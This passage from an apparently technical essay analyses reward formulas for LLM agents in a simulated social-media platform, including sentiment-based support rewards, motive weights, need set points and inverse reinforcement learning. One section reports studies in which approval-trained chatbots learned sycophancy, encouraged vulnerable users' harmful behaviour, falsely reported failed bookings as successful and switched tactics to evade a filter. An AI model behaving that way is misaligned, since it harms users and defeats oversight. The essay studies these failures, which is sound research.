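| One warm (+0.8) and one hostile (−0.8) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One hostile message (−0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| One message as hostile as possible (−1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Schneider and colleagues found that agents scored comparatively high on emotional support, which they attribute to most agents' generally positive behaviour. Under the first version, one faintly friendly message is enough for nearly full marks, whatever the value of β, so high scores are weak evidence that agents learned to seek support.

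### Insults, silence and sad friends

The revision penalises isolation and hostility equally only when a message has a sentiment of exactly −1, although Schneider and colleagues say that it does so in general. Any milder insult scores higher than silence, so an agent that everyone ignores can gain by provoking one. Under the first version with β at −1, the agent would have lost half a point for the same insult.

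Provoking others earns more than being friendly only if friendly messages rarely get replies. Suppose a rude comment always draws a reply with a sentiment of −0.6, which earns 0.2, while a friendly message earns 0.9 if it draws a reply at +0.8 and nothing if no one answers. Friendliness then earns more on average if more than about 22% of friendly messages get a reply. Since most of the agents behaved positively, this loophole probably mattered little in the published runs. It could matter more in a simulation with many disagreeable personas or a large crowd competing for replies.

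Averaging also makes ten warm messages worth no more than one, and a neutral message lowers the score of an agent that has already received a warm one. This conflicts with some of the research that Schneider and colleagues cite to explain how ties form. In a 1988 review, *Social relationships and health*, House, Landis and Umberson concluded that people with few social relationships were at greater risk of death. The evidence was more consistent for the quantity of relationships than for their quality. The revision is consistent with this research in giving isolation the lowest score, but it does not reward quantity beyond the first message.

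A negative sentiment score can indicate sadness as well as hostility. Suppose an agent has received one warm message, scored +0.8, and then a friend writes that it has lost its job and cannot sleep, which scores −0.7. The agent's reward falls from 0.90 to 0.53. People who support each other have to listen to bad news, but this formula penalises the agents others confide in.

A designer could fix the arithmetic by adding up the sentiment scores and passing the total through the S-shaped function tanh, as in

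(1 + tanh(total sentiment)) / 2

Silence would then score 0.5, an insult rated −0.6 would score 0.23, one warm message 0.83 and two 0.96. A neutral message would leave the score unchanged, and provoking an insult would never raise it. The friend's bad news would still lower the score, because that problem comes from the sentiment measure itself.

### Why sentiment is a poor measure of support

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Carolyn Cutrona and Julie Suhr distinguished five types of supportive behaviour in research on married couples. The table illustrates each type with a reply to someone whose house has flooded. The last column is a guess at how a program that relies mainly on emotional wording would score each reply. Schneider and colleagues do not name the tool they used, and a capable language model could do better if it were told to rate support instead of tone.

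| Type of support | Possible reply | Likely sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | "I'm so sorry. Losing all that is heartbreaking." | Negative |
| Esteem | "You did brilliantly getting everyone out." | Positive |
| Informational | "Photograph the damage before you clear up." | Neutral |
| Tangible | "I can bring a pump round at six." | Neutral |
| Network | "The residents' group meets on Tuesday." | Neutral |
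| None (flattery) | "You're amazing, never change!" | Very positive |

The offer of a pump may be the most useful reply, but it gives the recipient a reward of only 0.5, while the flattery could give almost 1. The condolence may score below 0.5 because it acknowledges the loss. An agent therefore scores higher by announcing good news and receiving congratulations than by admitting that it is in trouble.

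The best reply also depends on the stage of the conversation. For a 2021 dataset of support conversations called ESConv, Liu, Zheng and colleagues divided support into exploring the problem, comforting the person and helping them act. Exploring a problem mostly means asking questions, which tend to be neutral in tone.

The reward goes to the agent that receives support. An agent that comforts someone earns nothing from it unless somebody responds warmly, so the planning prompt recommends a supportive tone as a way to elicit supportive replies. The reward gives agents no reason to write to someone too upset to answer.

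### Rewarding the helper for the other person's mood

Researchers who train chatbots for emotional support have tried a more direct approach, rewarding the chatbot if the other person feels better. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated users. Each user, played by the language model DeepSeek-V3, had a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user reasoned about how the reply had made it feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the chatbot's reward was the final emotion score divided by 100.

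Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 such scenarios. On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated user, Qwen's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, scored 82.4. The share of Qwen's conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and Qwen lost less than two points on tests of mathematics and instruction following.

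During training, the model began to praise users and express empathy more often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it might also mean that the simulated users preferred sympathy to help. The choice of users did affect performance. When Wang and colleagues trained the model with more demanding users who hid their feelings, it reached only 66.4 on the same benchmark, perhaps because it seldom succeeded and so had little to learn from.

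The large gain may partly reflect the model's skill at pleasing this kind of user. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested the RLVER model with three newer language models as judges. They used the simulated-user benchmark (SentientBench) and EQ-Bench 3, which tests emotional intelligence through role play and transcript analysis. The table also includes CARE, their own training method.

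| Test and judge | Untrained | RLVER | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentientBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| SentientBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| SentientBench, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQ-Bench 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQ-Bench 3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |

RLVER greatly improved the model on conversations like those it had trained on, but hardly improved it on EQ-Bench 3. CARE did better than RLVER on both.

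CARE replaces the emotion score with a marking scheme that changes during the conversation. Before each reply, one model writes and weights criteria under three headings: understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. A second model then marks the reply against these criteria. The first model was trained partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. It came to emphasise feelings early in a conversation and understanding later.

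Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology compared replies from three trained models without knowing which model wrote each one. They chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time and RLVER's 24.6%. Their choices are better evidence than a simulated user's mood, but they still measure which reply people like. Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

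### Users who want to hear that they are right

People often want others to take their side, so a reward based on their reactions teaches a model to side with them, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users had a hidden wish to be told they had done nothing wrong. The team trained the same Qwen model with different proportions of these users, from none to half.

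To test the results, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged 500 of the writers to be at fault and 500 not to be. The untrained model told 34% of those at fault that they were not in the wrong, without mentioning any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points, so a pool in which they make up half adds roughly 16 to 22 points.

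After training, the model sided more often both with writers who were at fault and with those who were not, but it was no worse at telling the two groups apart. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the effect. Training raised the model's rate of siding with at-fault writers by 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request.

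Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with another model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater had no information about what the user wanted, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Increasing the share of validation-seeking users from zero to half still raised endorsement of at-fault writers who asked for honesty by 13 points, compared with 17 under the emotion score. The conversation included users' responses, so their preferences probably influenced the rating. Improving the scoring rule may therefore have little effect if users still reward flattery.

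By contrast, when the training conversations included what each user wanted, the model sided with at least 96% of users who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already observed such targeting in a more harmful form in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. Some gave good ratings when it encouraged them, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user's knowledge, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

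In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. Those users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. When it had to write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

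The simulated users in both studies behaved as their designers specified, so the results do not show how often real users reward flattery or harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that their finding matters even if such users are rare, because 2% of users were enough to produce it. Approval had a less consistent effect in El and Zou's experiment with social media posts, where only one of two models invented more figures.

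Every agent on Schneider and colleagues' platform remembers its relationships, so it could learn which partners respond well to praise. But its parameters stay fixed, and it has only 15 rounds to learn. It is an open question whether agents would begin to target each other under these conditions.

### Warmth and accuracy

A model can become less accurate by learning a warm style, even when it isn't rewarded for winning approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the warm replies.

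The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The gap was 7.4 points overall, but grew to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* reports a similar effect of emotional context on sycophancy.

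Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so the training procedure alone does not explain the decline. A general loss of capability does not explain it either, because all but the smallest of the warm models performed about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. This result is more relevant to a simulation that changes only the prompt.

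Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's point of view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad. Advice from these models could also make people less willing to apologise and more certain that they were right.

An agent that is rewarded for receiving flattery may be realistic in a digital twin of human users. The agents that flatter it are less realistic, since language models side with people more often than other people do. Rewarding agents for receiving friendly messages would widen this difference if it led them to write more flattering messages themselves.

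### Measuring accuracy and lasting benefit separately

Designers could address these problems without giving up warmth. They could reward warmth and accuracy together, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, or train on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising models for people's long-term well-being, and warns that rewarding affirmation teaches a model to confuse emotional support with endorsement of the user's beliefs.

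Some evidence suggests that how satisfying a conversation feels at the time can differ from how much it benefits the person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one. Over time, the affirming AI made interacting with other humans feel harder and less satisfying, an effect that a rating at the end of a conversation could not have captured.

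Attempts to add a second measure during training have had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, even if the user had liked them. This often reduced the harmful behaviour. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which GPT-4o mini was less likely to detect. Williams and colleagues also mixed in standard safety examples, making up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful, although it looked safer on the usual tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

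Zhang and colleagues subtracted reward when the model endorsed users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour. This penalty lowered endorsement in some runs and raised it in another. A penalty that applied when the user was at fault eliminated endorsement in one run, reduced it in a second and failed in a third. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend either penalty as a solution.

Other proposals penalise emotional tone, which may be the wrong target. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests reducing the reward when a reply's sentiment is too similar to the user's:

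helpfulness − 0.1 × (similarity − 0.3)

The penalty applies only when the similarity exceeds 0.3, so it is at most 0.07. The paper presents these values as a theoretical starting point. A sincere condolence would be penalised for matching the user's sadness, while a cheerful assurance that the user had done nothing wrong might not be. Zhang and colleagues found that endorsement rose in their trained models but a standard measure of emotional validation did not, because the measure also counted warm replies that told users they were at fault. A useful check has to measure agreement separately from warmth.

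The quality of the judge also matters. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to talk like people. When a small language model judged their replies to set the reward, the models produced very long replies, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. A reward based on length led to other tricks. These tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. Better judges may therefore prevent some of this behaviour, though the booking example suggests that a model can also switch to behaviour its judge does not recognise.

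In a simulation, unlike in a real support service, the designer can decide in advance what would help. Suppose an agent's house has flooded, and it will lose its insurance payment unless it files a claim by round six. A few other agents know about the deadline. Half of the support reward could come from a separate model's estimate of whether the agent feels better after each round, and half from whether it files the claim in time. A message that passes on the deadline would then be worth more than another compliment, and an agent that received only flattery could earn at most half the reward. The designer could also give credit to the agent that supplied the information, so that helping would be rewarded even if nobody thanked it.

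This would work for problems that have a solution. Someone grieving for a parent may need only company, and the reward would then have to depend mostly on the mood estimate. To keep it from simply rewarding flattery, the designer could test the agents on the Reddit posts before and after a run. The aim would be for the agents to take a writer's side as often as human commenters do, since people also reassure friends who are in the wrong.

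## Combining motives into one score, and estimating it from behaviour

Few people use social media for only one reason. Within ten minutes, someone may post a holiday picture, answer a cousin's message and read about an election. Schneider and colleagues therefore combine the five rewards into one score, using the same formula in both versions of their paper:

λ₁ × social interaction + λ₂ × information seeking + λ₃ × self-presentation + λ₄ × coordination + λ₅ × emotional support

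Each λ is a motive weight, the share of one motive in the agent's total score. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Schneider and colleagues intend them to represent users with different goals, or platforms that favour different kinds of engagement. For example, a designer might put most of the weight on self-presentation for a picture-sharing site and on social interaction for a messaging app.

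### Why mixed motives don't produce mixed behaviour

Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.6 on self-presentation and 0.4 on social interaction. Posts count only towards self-presentation, direct exchanges (comments or messages) count only towards social interaction, and both use up the same three actions per round. With the trade-off parameter β at 0.5 for both rewards, a post adds 0.6 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.10, to the total, and a direct exchange adds 0.4 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.067. If the responses of other agents stay the same, the best plan is therefore three posts, even though the weights might suggest about three posts for every two direct exchanges.

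The total is linear in the number of posts, so replacing a message with a post always changes the score by the same amount. If one replacement raises the score, the next one does too. The agent would therefore also write three posts if its weight on self-presentation were 0.51 or 0.99. At 0.49 it would write three messages, and at 0.5 every split would score the same. A designer who spread the weights of 100 users evenly between 0 and 1 would get only two kinds of user, those who write only posts and those who write only messages.

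If every post gets the same number of likes, the first version of the self-presentation reward raises the value of each post by the same amount, so the best plan is still all posts or all messages.

Under the revision, mixing posts and messages can still be the best plan, because only the first of several equally popular posts raises the feedback half of the self-presentation reward. If every post gets 15 likes, one post and two messages is best for self-presentation weights between about 0.37 and 0.5. The coordination reward can have a similar effect, because it gives credit only once for answering each person. For example, an agent might have weights of 0.5 on self-presentation, 0.3 on social interaction and 0.2 on coordination, and one direct message to answer. The reply adds 0.15, a post that nobody votes on adds 0.083, and a message to anyone else adds 0.05, so the agent does best to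 reply once and post twice.

An LLM agent may also mix its actions for reasons unrelated to the score. The planning prompt includes an instruction to increase what the agent values "in these proportions", followed by the weights, and a model could easily read this as meaning that it should divide its actions 60 to 40. (The coach uses the weights in yet another way, as target scores.) Such an agent would look more human than one that only posts, but it would score lower than it could. Schneider and colleagues report how the five rewards changed over the rounds, but not how agents with different weights divided their actions.

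### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

When the five rewards are combined into one score, a motive affects an agent's choices only to the extent that the agent can change the corresponding reward. Similarly, if a teacher averages two exams and everyone scores 70 on one of them, the other exam alone decides the ranking.

With β at 0.5 and other agents' responses fixed, an agent can raise its self-presentation reward by 0.5 by writing three posts instead of none. It can do the same for social interaction with three direct exchanges. Replies can raise coordination by up to 0.5, but only if someone wrote to the agent in the previous round. Information seeking and emotional support depend on what others write, so the agent can do little to change either reward in the current round. If all five weights are 0.2, these two motives make up 40% of the total weight but have almost no influence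 on the plan.

This can produce the opposite of what the designer intended. An agent with a weight of 0.9 on information seeking and 0.1 on self-presentation is presumably meant to mostly read. But the feed determines its information-seeking reward whatever the agent does, so only the self-presentation reward differs between plans. Its best plan is therefore to post three times per round, the same as for an agent rewarded only for self-presentation.

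The trade-off parameters also change the effect of each weight. If β is 0.2 for self-presentation and 0.8 for social interaction, the part of the reward that the agent controls is four times as large for posts as for messages. The agent then sends messages only if its weight on social interaction is above 0.8 or if it expects something in return.

A designer could rescale each reward by the range that agents can reach through their own actions. This would work for self-presentation and social interaction. But agents can barely change their information-seeking reward through their actions, so rescaling it would mostly magnify chance differences in what the feed shows them. That reward needs a different formula, such as the one for getting a question answered.

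### Silent readers

Schneider and colleagues expect different motives to produce different levels of activity, from prolific creators to "lurkers", who read without posting. Yet none of the rewards is higher for silence than for activity, unless other agents respond badly. An agent with all its weight on information seeking comes closest to lurking, because it has no reason either to write or to stay silent. Any weight on self-presentation or social interaction gives it a reason to write.

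The cost per action discussed earlier could produce both readers and creators, even if it were the same for every agent. For the agent with a weight of 0.1 on self-presentation, a post adds only 0.017 to the total, so a cost of 0.02 per action would keep it from posting. An agent with all its weight on self-presentation gains 0.167 per post and would continue to post.

### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns, suggested earlier as a remedy for flooding, can make an active agent mix posts and messages if they apply to both, whereas a penalty doesn't. One way to apply them is to replace the share of posts and the share of direct exchanges with their square roots. The table shows the part of the score that the agent controls, with weights of 0.6 on self-presentation and 0.4 on social interaction, and β still at 0.5.

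| Plan | Current formula | With square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Three messages | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One post, two messages | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Two posts, one message | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Three posts | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With square roots, the agent's best plan is two posts and one message. Three posts are best only when the weight on self-presentation exceeds about 0.76, and three messages only when it falls below about 0.24. Varying the weights now produces four kinds of user instead of two, the most that three actions allow if nobody stays silent.

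The agent would still repeat the same plan every round. A person who spent yesterday evening chatting may want to be left alone today, and a formula that does not take earlier rounds into account cannot represent that.

### Needs with set points

Some designers give agents needs instead, which persist from one round to the next. A need has a current level and a set point, the level at which the agent is content. The current level falls over time, suitable activities raise it, and the agent tries to keep it close to the set point. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built LLM agents of this kind in *Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy*. The set point for social contact was 9 for an extremely sociable agent and 7 for a slightly sociable one.

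Suppose the level falls by one point per round and a conversation raises it by three. If an agent has a set point of 7 and its level has dropped to 6, talking would raise the level to 9, which is further from the set point, so the agent stays silent. One round later the level is 5, and a conversation takes it to 8, which is closer to the set point. The agent ends up talking every third round and has no reason to write in between. If it also has a need for recognition, it can use the other rounds to post.

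A higher set point doesn't necessarily make an agent talk more often. Over a long run, the agent only has to talk enough to replace the social satisfaction that fades, which in this example takes one conversation every three rounds whether the set point is 7 or 8. A designer who wants sociable agents to talk more should also make that satisfaction fade faster.

The city simulator that *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) rebuilt for its tests uses thresholds instead of set points. It measures the share of the day in which an agent's core needs stay above a target. When the agent has free time, the language model proposes two to four activities and picks the one it predicts will raise satisfaction most. A threshold suits a need such as money, where a surplus does no harm, but is less suited to social contact, because people can have too much of it.

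Needs do not cover everything that motivates people. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) objects that the needs in such systems are often reactive, like hunger, and don't capture how people weigh one value against another. For example, someone may defend an unpopular opinion out of principle rather than to satisfy a depleted need.

### Agents that consider other people's satisfaction

*Beyond Self-Interest* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added other people's needs to the calculation. It used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own interests against those of others. Each agent is altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive, and has eight desires with levels from 0 to 10. These desires include comfort, recognition, achievement and a sense of superiority. The desire for superiority comes closer to a competitive motive than any of Schneider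 and colleagues' five rewards.

According to the *Appendix of Beyond Self-Interest* (2026), most set points lie between 7.5 and 9, and they normally stay fixed during a run. An agent that receives a lot of recognition therefore doesn't come to expect more. In Lindström and colleagues' model of Instagram users, by contrast, the expected reward rises with experience.

After each action, the language model estimates how the agent's own desires have changed and then estimates the levels of the other agents' desires. The program averages the differences between levels and set points, counting none as more than four points, and adds a constant so that the result is positive. This gives one satisfaction score for the agent and one for the others, from which the program computes an angle:

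arctan(others' satisfaction / own satisfaction)

The angle is 45 degrees when the agent and the others are equally satisfied, and larger when the others are more satisfied. Each personality type has its own range of permitted angles. The language model proposes several actions, and the agent is supposed to choose the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within its range.

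This rule can lead an altruist to a choice that is worse for everyone. Suppose the altruist's permitted range starts at 55 degrees. One action would give both sides a satisfaction score of 6, for an angle of 45 degrees. Another would give the agent 3 and the others 5, for an angle of 59 degrees. The rule excludes the first action and permits the second. This happens because the angle depends only on the ratio between the two scores. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), which had already used such an angle to reward agents, notes that it does not depend on the overall size of the rewards. A language model might still pick the better action, since the program corrects deviations by changing the prompt and does not force a choice.

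Lin and colleagues asked language models to rate each action from 1 to 5 for how human it seemed. They compared their agents with the earlier desire-driven agents and with a method based on habits.

| Setting | Habits | Desires | Desires and social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Workplace | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Family | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Desires alone did no better than habits in any setting, and did worse at school and at work. The large improvement came with social value orientation, but the test may have favoured it. The judge knew each agent's personality type and rated how well the action suited it. Its instructions included an example in which an altruistic student who helps a classmate gets full marks. Lin and colleagues' agents had a prompt describing exactly how someone of their type reacts to other people's fortunes, while the other methods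 did not model social value orientation explicitly. The prompt may therefore have produced much of the difference even without the angles. The researchers also did not compare the agents' actions with records of what people do in such situations.

### Estimating rewards from behaviour

All these designs start from a theory of what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates a reward function that would explain people's recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well.

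Two of the platform's designers had already used this method on Reddit. Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 5.9 million interactions involving 662 users. They drew the users from 15 subreddits, communities devoted to topics such as politics, football or the video game Minecraft. Each user was more active in one of these communities than anywhere else on Reddit.

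Before estimating rewards, Yuan and colleagues had a language model label every reply as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. They then turned each user's history into a sequence of states and actions. The 12 states describe what has just happened, such as the user starting a thread or receiving a reply that disagrees. The six actions are waiting for a reply, starting a thread, commenting on a post, and three kinds of reply (agreeing, neutral and disagreeing).

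For each user, the program begins with a guess at how rewarding each state is. From this guess it works out the value of every action, which includes the rewards the action is likely to lead to later. It doesn't assume that people always take the best action, only that they take better ones more often. If replying has a value of 2 and waiting a value of 1, and there are no other options, the modelled user replies with probability

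e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

where e is about 2.718. The program compares the behaviour it would expect under its guess with the real record. If the real user reached a state more often than the modelled one would, the program raises the reward for that state. It repeats this step up to 1,000 times.

The result for each user is a reward function and a policy, which is a table of the probability of each action in each state. Yuan and colleagues grouped users with similar policies and found five types.

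| Type | Users | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Thread creators | 25 | Start threads and rarely return to them |
| Root only | 114 | Comment directly on posts and do little else |
| Root favoured | 263 | Mostly comment on posts, with occasional replies to other comments |
| Balanced | 136 | Do both, with a slight preference for replies |
| Disagreers | 124 | Reply to disagree, especially with people who have disagreed, and seldom wait for an answer |

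Disagreers make up 19% of the users, and none of Schneider and colleagues' five rewards describes what they do. The social interaction reward doesn't depend on tone, and it also counts comments received, which disagreers don't seem to wait for. The emotional support reward makes a hostile exchange less attractive, because the replies are likely to be hostile too. On the platform, such a user could only come from a disagreeable persona, and the score would not reinforce that persona's behaviour.

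This matters for a simulated debate about climate change. Disagreers were common in the subreddits for news and politics, and there were none in the subreddits for memes, teenagers and Minecraft. But a political topic alone was not enough, since only five of the 45 users in a community of Donald Trump's supporters were disagreers. Yuan and colleagues read 100 comments from that community and found much abuse, but it was mostly aimed at outsiders about whom the members agreed.

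The five types are less certain than they look in the table. The model that labelled the replies was right about 68% of the time on its test data, so it probably mislabelled many of them. Two groups of users scored best on one standard measure and ten on another, and Yuan and colleagues chose five as a compromise. They also left out votes, because the data do not show when users cast them.

The types are groups of policies, not of rewards. Yuan and colleagues could have built similar tables by counting how often each user took each action in each state. Estimating a reward is worth the extra effort only if the reward itself is informative, such as for predicting how the user would behave under different conditions.

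### The rewards of troll accounts

Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) worked directly with the rewards in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They studied 342 troll accounts on Twitter and 1,981 other accounts. People ran the troll accounts, which the US Congress had linked to a Russian influence campaign during the 2016 election.

The mix of actions alone did not separate trolls from other accounts. When Luceri and colleagues clustered accounts by how often they tweeted, retweeted, replied and mentioned others, trolls appeared in all five clusters and made up no more than 17% of any cluster.

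They then included feedback. An account could tweet, retweet, reply or do nothing in each of three situations, which were after someone had shared its content, after someone had replied to or mentioned it, and after no response. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated a reward for each of these 12 combinations, separately for every account. A classifier given only these 12 rewards correctly identified 79.5% of the trolls and 83.2% of the other accounts. Given one troll and one other account, it would pick out the troll 89.1% of the time.

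On average, the estimated reward for writing a new tweet was higher for trolls than for ordinary users, whatever response they had just received. Ordinary users seemed to care more about having their content shared. In the self-presentation formula, the trolls resemble agents with β close to 0, which earn their reward by posting, as one would expect of people whose job is to post. The ordinary users resemble agents with a higher β.

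The classifier's success shows that the 12 numbers capture a real difference in behaviour, but not that they measure motives. All the data also came from one political event, so trolls with other aims might look different. The dataset includes only moments when an account was active or someone engaged with it, so it contains no case of an account that got no response and then did nothing. The estimated reward for silence in that situation is therefore not based on any observations. Silent readers are hard to find in such data, and they are also hard to represent with the five designed rewards.

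### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions can fit any given record of behaviour. In the earlier example, values of 12 and 11 would give the same probability of 0.73 as values of 2 and 1, because only the difference counts. That ambiguity is harmless, since both pairs predict the same behaviour under all conditions. Other ambiguities are a problem because reward functions that fit the same record can predict different behaviour under new conditions.

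If a user posts every day and gets about ten likes each time, a reward of 1 per post explains the record as well as a reward of 0.1 per like. But if the platform hides its likes, the user would carry on under the first reward and stop under the second. The two explanations correspond to β = 0 and β = 1 in the self-presentation formula, and more data from this user would not distinguish them as long as every post gets ten likes. A digital twin built on the wrong one would fail at the task described at the start, predicting the effect of a change to the platform.

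Variation in likes helps researchers estimate rewards, particularly when they control it, as Lindström and colleagues did in their meme experiment. A designer could also estimate rewards from data collected before a platform changed and check whether they predict what users did afterwards. Even a reward that passes this test may not transfer to another platform. The Reddit estimates include no action for sending a direct message, so researchers cannot use them to infer how much the same people would value sending one.

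Theory can also narrow down the possible explanations. Yuan, Ding and colleagues combined Abraham Maslow's theory of human needs with imitation learning in a simulator of daily activities. One program learns to produce records that a second program cannot tell from real ones. *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) proposes a more direct way to combine theory with observed behaviour. It gives each agent a weight for each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, and the weights add up to 1. Observed actions then update the estimate of these weights.

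A designer could estimate the five motive weights on the social media platform in the same way, but would first need to change the weighted sum. With the current sum, a user who only posts could have any weight on self-presentation above 0.5. A user who writes two posts for every message fits only a weight of exactly 0.5, unless the designer attributes the messages to chance. With the square roots, two posts and one message would imply a weight between 0.5 and about 0.76, and more actions per round would narrow the range.

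## How the score reaches the agent: prompts, coaching and training

An LLM agent does not automatically try to raise its reward score. A designer can write the score into the prompt, so that the agent reads it before it plans. Any resulting change in behaviour is in-context learning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Alternatively, the designer can train the model, adjusting its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Schneider and colleagues use prompts, and in some runs they add a coach.

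### What the agent reads before it plans

The planning prompt presents the platform as a game with many rounds. It includes the score from the agent's best round so far and a summary of what the agent did in that round. It then states the agent's "only goal", which is to increase what it values in proportion to its motive weights. The rest of the prompt covers the reward definitions, the agent's latest actions and scores, and the users and posts it can respond to.

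The prompt also contains a rule for each reward, which applies when that motive has a large weight. The table compares these rules with the revised formulas.

| Reward | Rule in the prompt | What the formula counts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Publish at least one post and end it with a clear question | Posts and the votes on them |
| Social interaction | Balance starting conversations and replying, and answer anyone who wrote last round | Comments and messages sent and received, whether or not they are replies |
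| Information seeking | Prefer topics not seen recently | Topics in the agent's feed |
| Coordination | Flag any mention of another user (a closing reminder adds that mentions help) | Mentions of the agent, and people whose direct messages it answers |
| Emotional support | Use a supportive tone to draw supportive replies | Tone of the messages received |

Some of this advice does not match the formula. A question at the end of a post is likely to attract comments, which do not raise the self-presentation score. The mismatch is worse for coordination, because an agent that mentions someone raises that user's score, not its own. If 3 of 60 posts and comments mention the agent, its share is 5%. If it then adds a post that mentions somebody else, its share drops to 3 of 61, or 4.9%. It gains only if the other user mentions it in return. Answering a direct message raises coordination, but the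 prompt lists this as advice for social interaction. The misplaced advice may be one reason agents found coordination hard to learn.

The rules also make rising scores hard to interpret. An agent that reads an instruction to be supportive may well be supportive even if its score is missing or wrong. It learns from the reward only if the score itself affects what it does next.

The platform's rules cause part of the rise. Every agent has to post publicly in the first round, so nobody can receive a comment or a direct message. Social interaction therefore starts at 0 for everyone, as does emotional support under the revision. Agents cannot earn the reward for answering direct messages until round three. Even agents acting at random would probably score higher on these three rewards in round three than in round one.

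The voting prompt may also raise scores. According to the prompt, an agent's votes affect how others see it and so influence its future rewards. None of the formulas counts the votes an agent casts, so any such effect would have to come from how others treat it later. An agent that believes the prompt has a reason to like posts generously to win goodwill. That would raise self-presentation scores across the platform even if the posts got no better.

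### A coach with a different aim

The coach writes three to five one-sentence tips before the agent plans. Each tip names an action, a topic, a tone, and either a user or a well-liked post to respond to. The agent must follow each tip unless it is impossible to carry out. The coach therefore makes many of the agent's decisions, so comparing runs with and without it measures the value of a second planner more than how well the agent learns.

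The coach's prompt describes its job as closing the gaps between the agent's current scores and its "target weights". The program lists the rewards in order of how far each one falls below its target. A motive weight of 0.6 is therefore treated as a score to reach, whereas in the weighted sum it is a multiplier. Reaching the targets and maximising the weighted sum can favour different plans. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with weights of 0.6 on self-presentation and 0.4 on social interaction, and assumes that β is 0.5 and nobody responds.

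| Plan | Self-presentation | Social interaction | Weighted sum | Total shortfall from targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
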